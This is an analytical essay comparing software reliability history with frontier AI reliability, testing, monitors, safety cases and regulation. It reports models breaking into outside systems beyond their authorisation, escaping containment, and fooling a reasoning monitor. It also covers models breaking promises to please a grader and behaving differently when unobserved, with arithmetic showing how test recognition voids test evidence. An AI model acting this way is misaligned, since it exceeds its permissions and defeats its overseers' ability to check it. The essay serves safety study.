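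On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) prints it in full. Gates wanted businesses to adopt .NET, Microsoft's new system for connecting programs over the internet, and warned that they wouldn't unless they trusted the company's software. He also mentioned the previous year's computer viruses and terrorist attacks. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the top.

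This time Microsoft gave up a large amount of development time. According to a USENIX conference slide citing the *New York Times*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February 2002 and train in security, which amounts to nearly 600 person-years. *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (Swoyer, 2003) reports that development of Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt" during the training.

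### The Security Development Lifecycle

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the permanent process that grew out of this emergency. During design, programmers list what an attacker might want and every route by which outside data could reach it. The security team considered this step, called threat modelling, the most valuable. Programmers then use static analysis, fuzzing and code reviews to look for mistakes along those routes, and switch off features that most customers don't need. A team from outside the project reviews the product before release. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the developers have to correct what caused them.

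Few of these methods were new, but product teams could no longer decline them, and senior managers now accepted the delay. Lipner and Howard say the first security reviews would have been much harder without active support from senior management.

Microsoft reported the results as counts of security bulletins, which are public notices that each describe one or more vulnerabilities and their fixes. Microsoft counted 40 critical or important bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and 9 for Windows Server 2003, each in the first 320 days after release. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports a smaller drop, from 62 bulletins to 24. The new version of IIS had only one bulletin in two years.

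A fall from 40 bulletins to 9 is too large to be chance, but bulletins are a crude measure. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft began releasing them monthly in October 2003, which made it easier to combine fixes. Microsoft had no formal severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so it had to rate that product's bulletins retrospectively. Switching off features also protects customers without removing any defects from the code. More people were probably looking for flaws in Windows by 2003, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to claim conclusively that the process worked.

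Worms still spread after the improvement. In late 2008, when the process had been mandatory for several years, Conficker infected millions of computers through a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, although Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared. Microsoft kept adding to the process, for example with the SLAM check for drivers.

The first bulletin counts came about two years after Gates's memo, which is fast compared with other changes in how companies write software. Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 fourteen years after Mason's memo. Redmond Channel Partner's *Viewpoint Windows Server 2003 Security* (2003) expected the improved systems to take several more years to make up even half of the servers in use, and desktop computers to reach that point a few years after that.

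### Did market power help?

Most of the methods for making software more reliable existed before 2001, so companies mainly lacked a motive to use them sooner. Geer and colleagues blamed Microsoft's dominance. The company used to ship software as early as it could, and within days each new product had so many users that customers couldn't avoid it, however bad it was. Geer and colleagues saw Microsoft's new willingness to postpone releases as further evidence of monopoly, because only a company without serious rivals could risk being late.

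Market dominance probably delayed the decision to improve and then made it easier to carry out. A smaller company that stopped work for a month might have lost its customers to a competitor.

The history of IIS supports the first half of this explanation. Microsoft had little competition on the desktop, but companies could replace IIS with Apache, a free program that already ran more websites. Gartner's advice was therefore a real threat, and it came shortly before the memo. But this is only one company's history, and fear for .NET or for Microsoft's reputation might have led Microsoft to act even without Apache.

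Buyers also respond mainly to trouble they can see. They notice weekly patches, but they can't tell which of two programs has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. Watts Humphrey told Fisher (2003), in *Turning Out Quality*, that even after the worms very few corporate buyers put security near the top of their list. Humphrey had an interest in saying so, because he was promoting his own methods for writing better software. But Microsoft had no plans to use those methods on the products it sold, even though it was trying them on an internal program whose manager expected the new version to have fewer than 25 defects, down from about 350.

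## Whether a model's faults can be specified, found and repaired

Buyers, courts and insurers can make a company want to improve its product, but its engineers still have to know how. The programmer of the hotel's billing program can say what the right bill is, find the faulty line, change it without disturbing the rest, and test the program on the kind of booking the hotel takes. Process standards, tools and failure reports all relied on some of these four abilities. The main technical dispute about frontier models is how far their developers have these abilities, because a model's fault may be spread across millions of parameters.

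### Saying what a model should do

Before engineers trust an autopilot, they describe the aircraft and weather it will work in, state what it must do there, look for ways it could cause harm, and write safety requirements that cover those hazards. After that, they specify how it will work and verify that the finished product works that way. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares this procedure with current practice in AI. The maker of a general model can't complete the first step, because it doesn't know whether customers will use the model for homework or in a chemical plant. It can't complete the verification either, because nobody knows in detail how a trained model works.

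One remedy is to narrow the setting in which a model is used. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the idea of defined operating conditions from self-driving cars. A safety requirement can be exact within such conditions. In the paper's example, a car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user who is travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Nobody can write such an exact rule for a chatbot that answers any question from anyone, because its operating conditions are not defined.

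Narrowing a system's task doesn't help with the systems that some AI companies most want to build. The makers of a spacecraft's sensor know how often it must send readings and how much error they can accept. Nobody could write such requirements for an AI system that is supposed to found a company and run it for years, because its owner wants it to make decisions that nobody has foreseen. Like the sensor, it may also have to work the first time in conditions its makers can't reproduce. Engineers can build a sensor that does so because they understand it well enough to predict how it will behave in those conditions.

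Defenders of specifications reply that developers already write long ones. These documents describe how a model should handle requests for weapons, medical questions and questions about whether it is conscious, and developers extend them as models gain abilities. They add that a specification doesn't have to list every right action, just as the law restricts what a company's founder may do without prescribing how she should succeed. That is a fair answer to the claim that specification is impossible. But engineers who have written a rule against breaking the law still need to know how to train a model that will follow it, and how to check that it will in circumstances no test has covered.

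Ordinary software never had complete specifications either. Shaw retells the story of a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. Engineers had told its programmers to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Shaw's practical goal is "sufficient correctness", which means deciding how sure people need to be of each important property and recording where the evidence for it came from. People need to be surer when a failure would do more damage, or when nobody is watching who could step in.

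By that standard a model could do some jobs with a partial specification, but even a partial one is easy to get wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test in which a model works as an airline's customer service agent and must follow rules about refunds and identity checks. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of the test's 50 tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the paper used only the other 26. Models scored noticeably better on those 26, especially at judging their own chances of success, because a model that is confident in a right answer gets marked as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

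Developers can specify prohibitions that a program can check, such as "pay no refund above the fare" or "connect to no computer outside this list". They can describe sound medical advice at length, but not in a form that lets a program check whether a new answer fits the description.

### Making a failure happen again

Programmers usually start looking for a defect by reproducing the failure. They can do this because software failures are systematic, as Khlaaf stresses, so the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design.

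Models are harder to pin down. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 of them, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task was

(2p − 1)²

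which is 1 for five successes or five failures, and only 0.04 for three successes out of five. Take two models that both succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks in every 100, and scores 1. Engineers can study the other 40 tasks, or keep the model away from them. The other model solves every task in three attempts out of five and scores 0.04, which leaves the engineers no group of tasks to investigate.

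Consistency was low in all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where providers allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A hotel's program with this fault might handle "cancel my booking" but not "I no longer need the room".

Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures of reliability and used some of them in an overall score, which averages consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. They reported rule-breaking separately. They deliberately excluded how often a model succeeds from their scores, so "reliability" here doesn't mean the probability of running without failure. Over 24 months, the overall score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much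 faster. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate, although on the research tasks they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

The study covers two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, and used another AI model to count broken rules. Developers have since released stronger models. A model that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, so rising ability could eventually solve the problem without any work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say no model they tested was close to that point.

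### Looking for the cause

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation that shows how far debugging a model can get. During security exercises, four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, although their instructions said they had no internet connection. Part of the cause was a misconfigured test environment that had left the connection open, which engineers can correct like any other software fault. It was much harder to explain why the models carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

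The investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and compared what it did next, much as a programmer changes one input at a time. One model became far less likely to go ahead when the evidence suggested that nobody had authorised its actions. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on another model, Claude Mythos 5, until that evidence was unambiguous. The method identifies circumstances that trigger a failure, but not what in the model responds to them.

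Anthropic also searched its training records for the source of what it called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing the task. It found examples but no single root cause. The behaviour had not become more common during training, which suggests that the training exercises did not directly reward it.

Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, could in principle find the missing cause. Its most ambitious aim was to explain every mechanism in a model. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from that aim during 2025. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that explaining a model completely has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately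 or within 6 to 18 months.

The more modest tools already have some use. Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into readable text. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring its deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, so engineers need to check it by intervening in the model.

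*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which researchers found an internal pattern that represented the grader, the automatic process that scores a model during training. When they pushed the model's activity away from this pattern, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell. This comes close to finding a faulty part, because it shows that the pattern affects behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

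Developers need these tools more than they did, because models' written reasoning, an easier source of evidence, is becoming less useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators read it much as programmers read a log file. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

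### Changing one behaviour and leaving the rest alone

The usual repair is more training. Anthropic simulated the most serious incident and tested several models in the simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models were willing to do so in about 30 per cent. Extra training exercises may explain part of the difference, since adding them reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

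A programmer would not call a defect fixed if it still appeared in 30 per cent of runs. The comparison is also between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of a single repair. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the 30 per cent figure applies to real systems.

Repairs to ordinary programs can also introduce new defects, but a programmer can see which lines a repair changed and concentrate her tests there. Retraining does not show a developer where to test, so she has to test even behaviour that seems unrelated to the repair.

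Worse, training may remove the symptom but leave the fault. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until she needs it. If developers find that a model deceives them in a test and train it until it passes, the model may have become honest, or it may have become better at recognising such tests. The score would be the same either way, but in the second case training would have turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

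Højmark and colleagues, who work at the AI safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, designed an experiment that can distinguish these cases. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which developed its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the models had no example to copy.

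Both versions then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Copy of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

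The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of programming test. Later copies increasingly followed the grader over users or leaders. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leaders, which makes it less likely that later copies had simply learned the documents better.

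The trend across training was weak or mixed on two of the four main tests. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users. The percentages also don't describe any product on sale, because the o3 copies had no safety training.

The late copy would still have scored well on an ordinary honesty test if it had taken honesty to be the grader's preference. Further training on such tests might only teach it more about graders. The researchers also examined models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. Training for a narrow kind of cheating had apparently made both models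 respond more to graders in general.

### Putting a guard outside the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and check what it does. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, separate programs that watch a system and block forbidden actions. A guard works well when checking an action is simpler than choosing it. For example, a short program can check that a refund doesn't exceed the fare, though it couldn't handle the conversation with the passenger. Engineers can specify, test and repair that program in the usual ways. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI developers mostly rely on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

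Anthropic's results mostly support guards. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, and the filters it ships with one of its models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious one. That monitor is itself an AI model, and it treated as true the model's written statement that the systems were simulated.

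How much a guard reduces risk depends partly on whether its mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and the guard misses one dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if the guard accepts the same argument that led the model to act, the rate could stay close to one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that engineers can't simply assume backup systems fail independently. A guard that enforces a fixed list of permitted connections is safer in this respect, because no argument can change the list.

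### What clean tests can prove

Even a developer who can't look inside a model can count its failures. Suppose it passes n independent tests, drawn in the same proportions as real use, without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

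because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show it. To limit failures to about one a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests.

Ten thousand tests are enough for a model that drafts replies for hotel staff to check, but they provide little evidence about a failure that could kill many people. Bloomfield and Rushby set the target for such risks at about one failure in a billion hours, as in aviation. To demonstrate that rate, a developer would need 3 billion hours without failure, which would take one copy of a model more than 340,000 years. AI developers have an advantage because they could run a million copies at once and finish in about four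 months. But someone, or some program, would have to recognise every failure in those 3 billion hours.

The tests must also be independent. If a developer produces 10,000 tests by rewording 100 situations, and all versions of a situation pass or fail together, the set counts as only 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3 in 100. Rewording does change the results of many models, so such a set probably counts as between 100 and 10,000 independent tests.

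The calculation breaks down if a model behaves differently when it is under test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, but fails at rate p in the rest and in real use. Only the unrecognised tests count, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ [(1 − r) × n]

If the model recognises nine in ten tests as tests, 10,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures a day at a billion daily uses. If it recognises all of them, the results put no upper limit on the failure rate. Running more tests doesn't solve this, because a developer who doesn't know what share the model recognises can't tell how many of the new tests count either.

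Anthropic's investigation gives some sign that models behave differently depending on whether anyone is watching. When investigators questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its actions, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models recognising a question about graders as a test and giving the answer they thought the testers wanted. For this reason, the researchers used invented documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the question.

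Tests can also fail to represent use simply because they omit a situation that arises in it. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of such serious behaviour because the company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain and calls designing evaluations that represent real use an open research problem.

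### Failures that nobody reports

If tests before release miss so much, developers will have to learn from use, and in two ways they are better placed to do so than Microsoft was. They run most frontier models on computers they control, so they can change a model for everyone at once without waiting for customers to install an update. Heavy use also exposes uncommon faults quickly. At a billion uses a day, a fault that appears once in 10 million uses appears 100 times a day.

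A software crash is obvious when it happens, but someone has to recognise a model's wrong answer or unauthorised action. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security exercises before publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. The search missed a set of records in which models had also had internet access. Staff came across those records in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

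Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found no further case as serious. Few makers of ordinary software could search such detailed records of their products' behaviour. But the search began only after people knew what to look for, and it used a model from the same family as those being checked, which might share some of the faults it was looking for.

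A developer can find a failure without understanding it. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated. By September it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, dated 9 October, on unintended actions during tests and internal use. Such actions are easy to miss. A user may complain about a bad answer, but if a model does something nobody asked for, there may be nobody waiting for the result who would notice the error.

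Once developers know about a problem, they can act quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (September 2026), published a month after the first disclosure, reports that the company had already added monitoring, secured its test environments more tightly, and set conditions for outside partners who run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Most of these changes were to the systems around the models. They should prevent similar incidents even though nobody has found the root cause of the behaviour.

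### How soon each tool could matter

The methods that worked for software suit faults that happen often, break a clear rule and leave a visible trace, such as wrong refunds, badly configured test environments and known ways around a filter. They help much less with faults that appear only when a model infers that it is unobserved, advice that experts would disagree about, or failures that are disastrous the first time they happen. The methods had similar limits with ordinary software, as the 737 MAX showed, but that software's defects didn't depend on whether anyone was testing it.

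Progress can be fast on the faults that suit these methods. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an automated method that would find at least as many weaknesses in certain safety filters as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Anthropic says it met the goal in October, less than eight months later. The company judged the result itself, and the method tests only the filters.

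| Tool | Faults it suits | How soon it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and limits on access | Actions that a program can check | Now |
| Repeated testing | Common failures in a well-defined job | Now |
| Automated attacks on filters | Known kinds of misuse | Now, after about eight months' work |
| Searches of past records | Failures that people know how to recognise | Weeks after they know what to look for |
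| Partial interpretability tools | Failures that don't show in a model's written reasoning | Some use now; more by mid-2027 to mid-2028 if Anthropic's plans succeed |
| Complete explanation and verification of a model | Rare and catastrophic failures | No credible date |

The dates given for interpretability are a research team's hopes, and similar hopes have been wrong before. Dijkstra expected that proving programs correct would transform programming within a decade, but it did not.

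Accurate forecasts of a model's failures would do much to settle the dispute. Before release, a developer would state how often the model will fail in specified ways, and outsiders would then check those forecasts against a random sample of real use. If the forecasts held for several models in a row, including for failures that a model might hide from a grader, that would be good evidence that the developer's tests represent real use.

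The other result would come from planted faults. One team would secretly train a fault into a model. A second team would have to find its cause, remove it, and show in situations neither team had used before that the fault was gone and other behaviour hadn't changed. Højmark and colleagues took a step towards this by training models to please a known party, but they tried only to detect the preference, not to repair it. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so success would be encouraging but not conclusive. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence, because teams that can't repair a planted fault are unlikely to do better with an accidental one.

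## Whether standards, audits and rivalry can bind a few AI developers

Forecasts of a model's failures would be of little use if nobody outside the company could check them, and few developers will open their records unless forced to. As of December 2026, frontier developers face five main sets of rules.

| Rules | What they demand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety frameworks | A process, with safeguards that the company judges sufficient | The company, and outsiders it invites |
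| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A process, and reports to the regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process | Auditors whom the company pays |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and keeping to what the company has published | State officials |
| US access before release | Access to the model | The US government |

None of the five limits how often a model may fail. They differ mainly in how much they let the developer decide.

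### Rules about process

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have made the risk small enough. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

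These thresholds can affect a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards, but it also ran the assessment and decided which safeguards were enough. Other developers have similar policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policies among their shared features. A company can therefore change a commitment that has become inconvenient.

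Developers can use the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers of the most capable models write a safety framework, define which risks they consider unacceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act, which gives the code more force than a company's own promises.

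ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. Like the Capability Maturity Model, the standard applies to the organisation, so two certified companies could release models that behave very differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the standard informs the company's approach, a weaker commitment than certification.

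### What California and Washington can demand

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe the risks of new models, and report serious incidents to the state. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that because AI changes so quickly, early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it.

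In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that California was wise to start with reporting, because regulators need data on incidents before they can tell which safeguards work. They also note that California's law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

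During internal security exercises, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, calls this a mistake. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the law's protection for employees who report dangers.

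New York and Illinois now also have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor signed further AI bills in September 2026, including some on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

The federal arrangement is less formal but has had more visible force. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.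 So officials can stop a release, but according to The Information, they were still refusing to share information about the framework in early November. Until the standard is published, developers can't design models to meet it and outsiders can't judge whether it is any good.

### How a safety case works

A safety case should connect this paperwork to a conclusion about a particular system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy record, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to write down each doubt next to the step it calls into question.

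Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that must not reach the internet. Part of the safety case might look like this:

- **Claim.** The model can't connect to any outside computer during this training run.
- **Argument.** Every connection has to pass through one gateway, which blocks them all.
- **Evidence.** Engineers inspected the network and found no other route. A second model spent a week trying to get out and failed.
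- **Doubt.** The second model is weaker than the one in training, which may find a way out that the weaker model missed.

The developer must then either address the doubt, for example by having its strongest model attack the gateway, or admit that it is accepting the remaining risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to ask how much a piece of evidence should change their minds, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Suppose the engineers start out thinking there is an even chance that the gateway is secure. If it has a hole, the weak model would still miss it 80 per cent of the time. After the weak model fails, the chance that the gateway is secure is

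0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56 per cent

If a stronger attacker would miss a hole only 5 per cent of the time, its failure to find one raises the chance that there is none to 95 per cent. Yet its test report could look almost identical to the weaker attacker's.

Even a good test supports only a narrow statement, such as "no model got out in a week of attempts". The developer needs an accepted theory to get from that to the broader statement that no model will get out. Aircraft engineers have such theories for many of their tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say AI assurance mostly lacks them, and that testing a model without understanding how it works gives "very low confidence". They don't think more effort with current methods will be enough, because a system that could cause great harm may need orders of magnitude more confidence than an everyday one. They consider complacency and confirmation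 bias the main dangers, so they suggest that someone also write a case arguing that the system is unsafe.

Lee and colleagues add problems specific to AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards in advance. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so a safety case can show only that the model does no worse than whatever people used before. And a business that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a hotel with a booking assistant, may find that the supplier has changed the model without notice, which could make the business's safety case out of date.

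### OpenAI's first safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. At the time, OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

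OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company made these changes in under two months, much faster than the adoption of inspections or maturity levels.

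These first measures deal with containment, but claims about the model itself are harder to support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written from a safety engineering viewpoint, examines two hazards: a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Testers can measure the first hazard by giving the model relevant tasks, but a model of the second kind would try to pass its tests.

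### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much of the evidence in any developer's safety case is visible only to its own staff. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

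METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

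Inside access to unreleased models makes it much harder to defend the view that AI progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could reach that view.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible. METR kept the right to say publicly that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

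Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an auditor, but METR still needs permission to return, unlike a regulator with a legal right to the records.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic had told METR more than it told the public. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would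 have been more informative. The public version would have satisfied a law that requires only disclosure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The review may have prompted this, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

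An outside team from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI has since set up a longer programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the programme's first resident assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

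### Standards against the speed of the models

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, each calendar year brings as much progress as two years used to. The table applies METR's range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, to several delays.

| Step | Calendar time | Equivalent progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR reviews an Anthropic risk report | About 3 months | 4 to 9 months |
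| OpenAI reconsiders its reports under the EU code | 6 months | 8 to 18 months |
| Microsoft's security process shows its first results | 2 years | 2.6 to 6 years |
| ISO carries out its regular review of a standard | 5 years | 6.5 to 15 years |
| The maturity framework leads to Motorola's defect figures | 10 years | 13 to 30 years |

The comparison is rough. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how closely that progress tracks danger. The ten years before Motorola's figures include the time a whole division took to change its habits, whereas OpenAI changed how it isolates its models within weeks. But on any of these figures, if it took a decade to show that a standard worked, the standard would by then apply to models very different from the ones it was written for.

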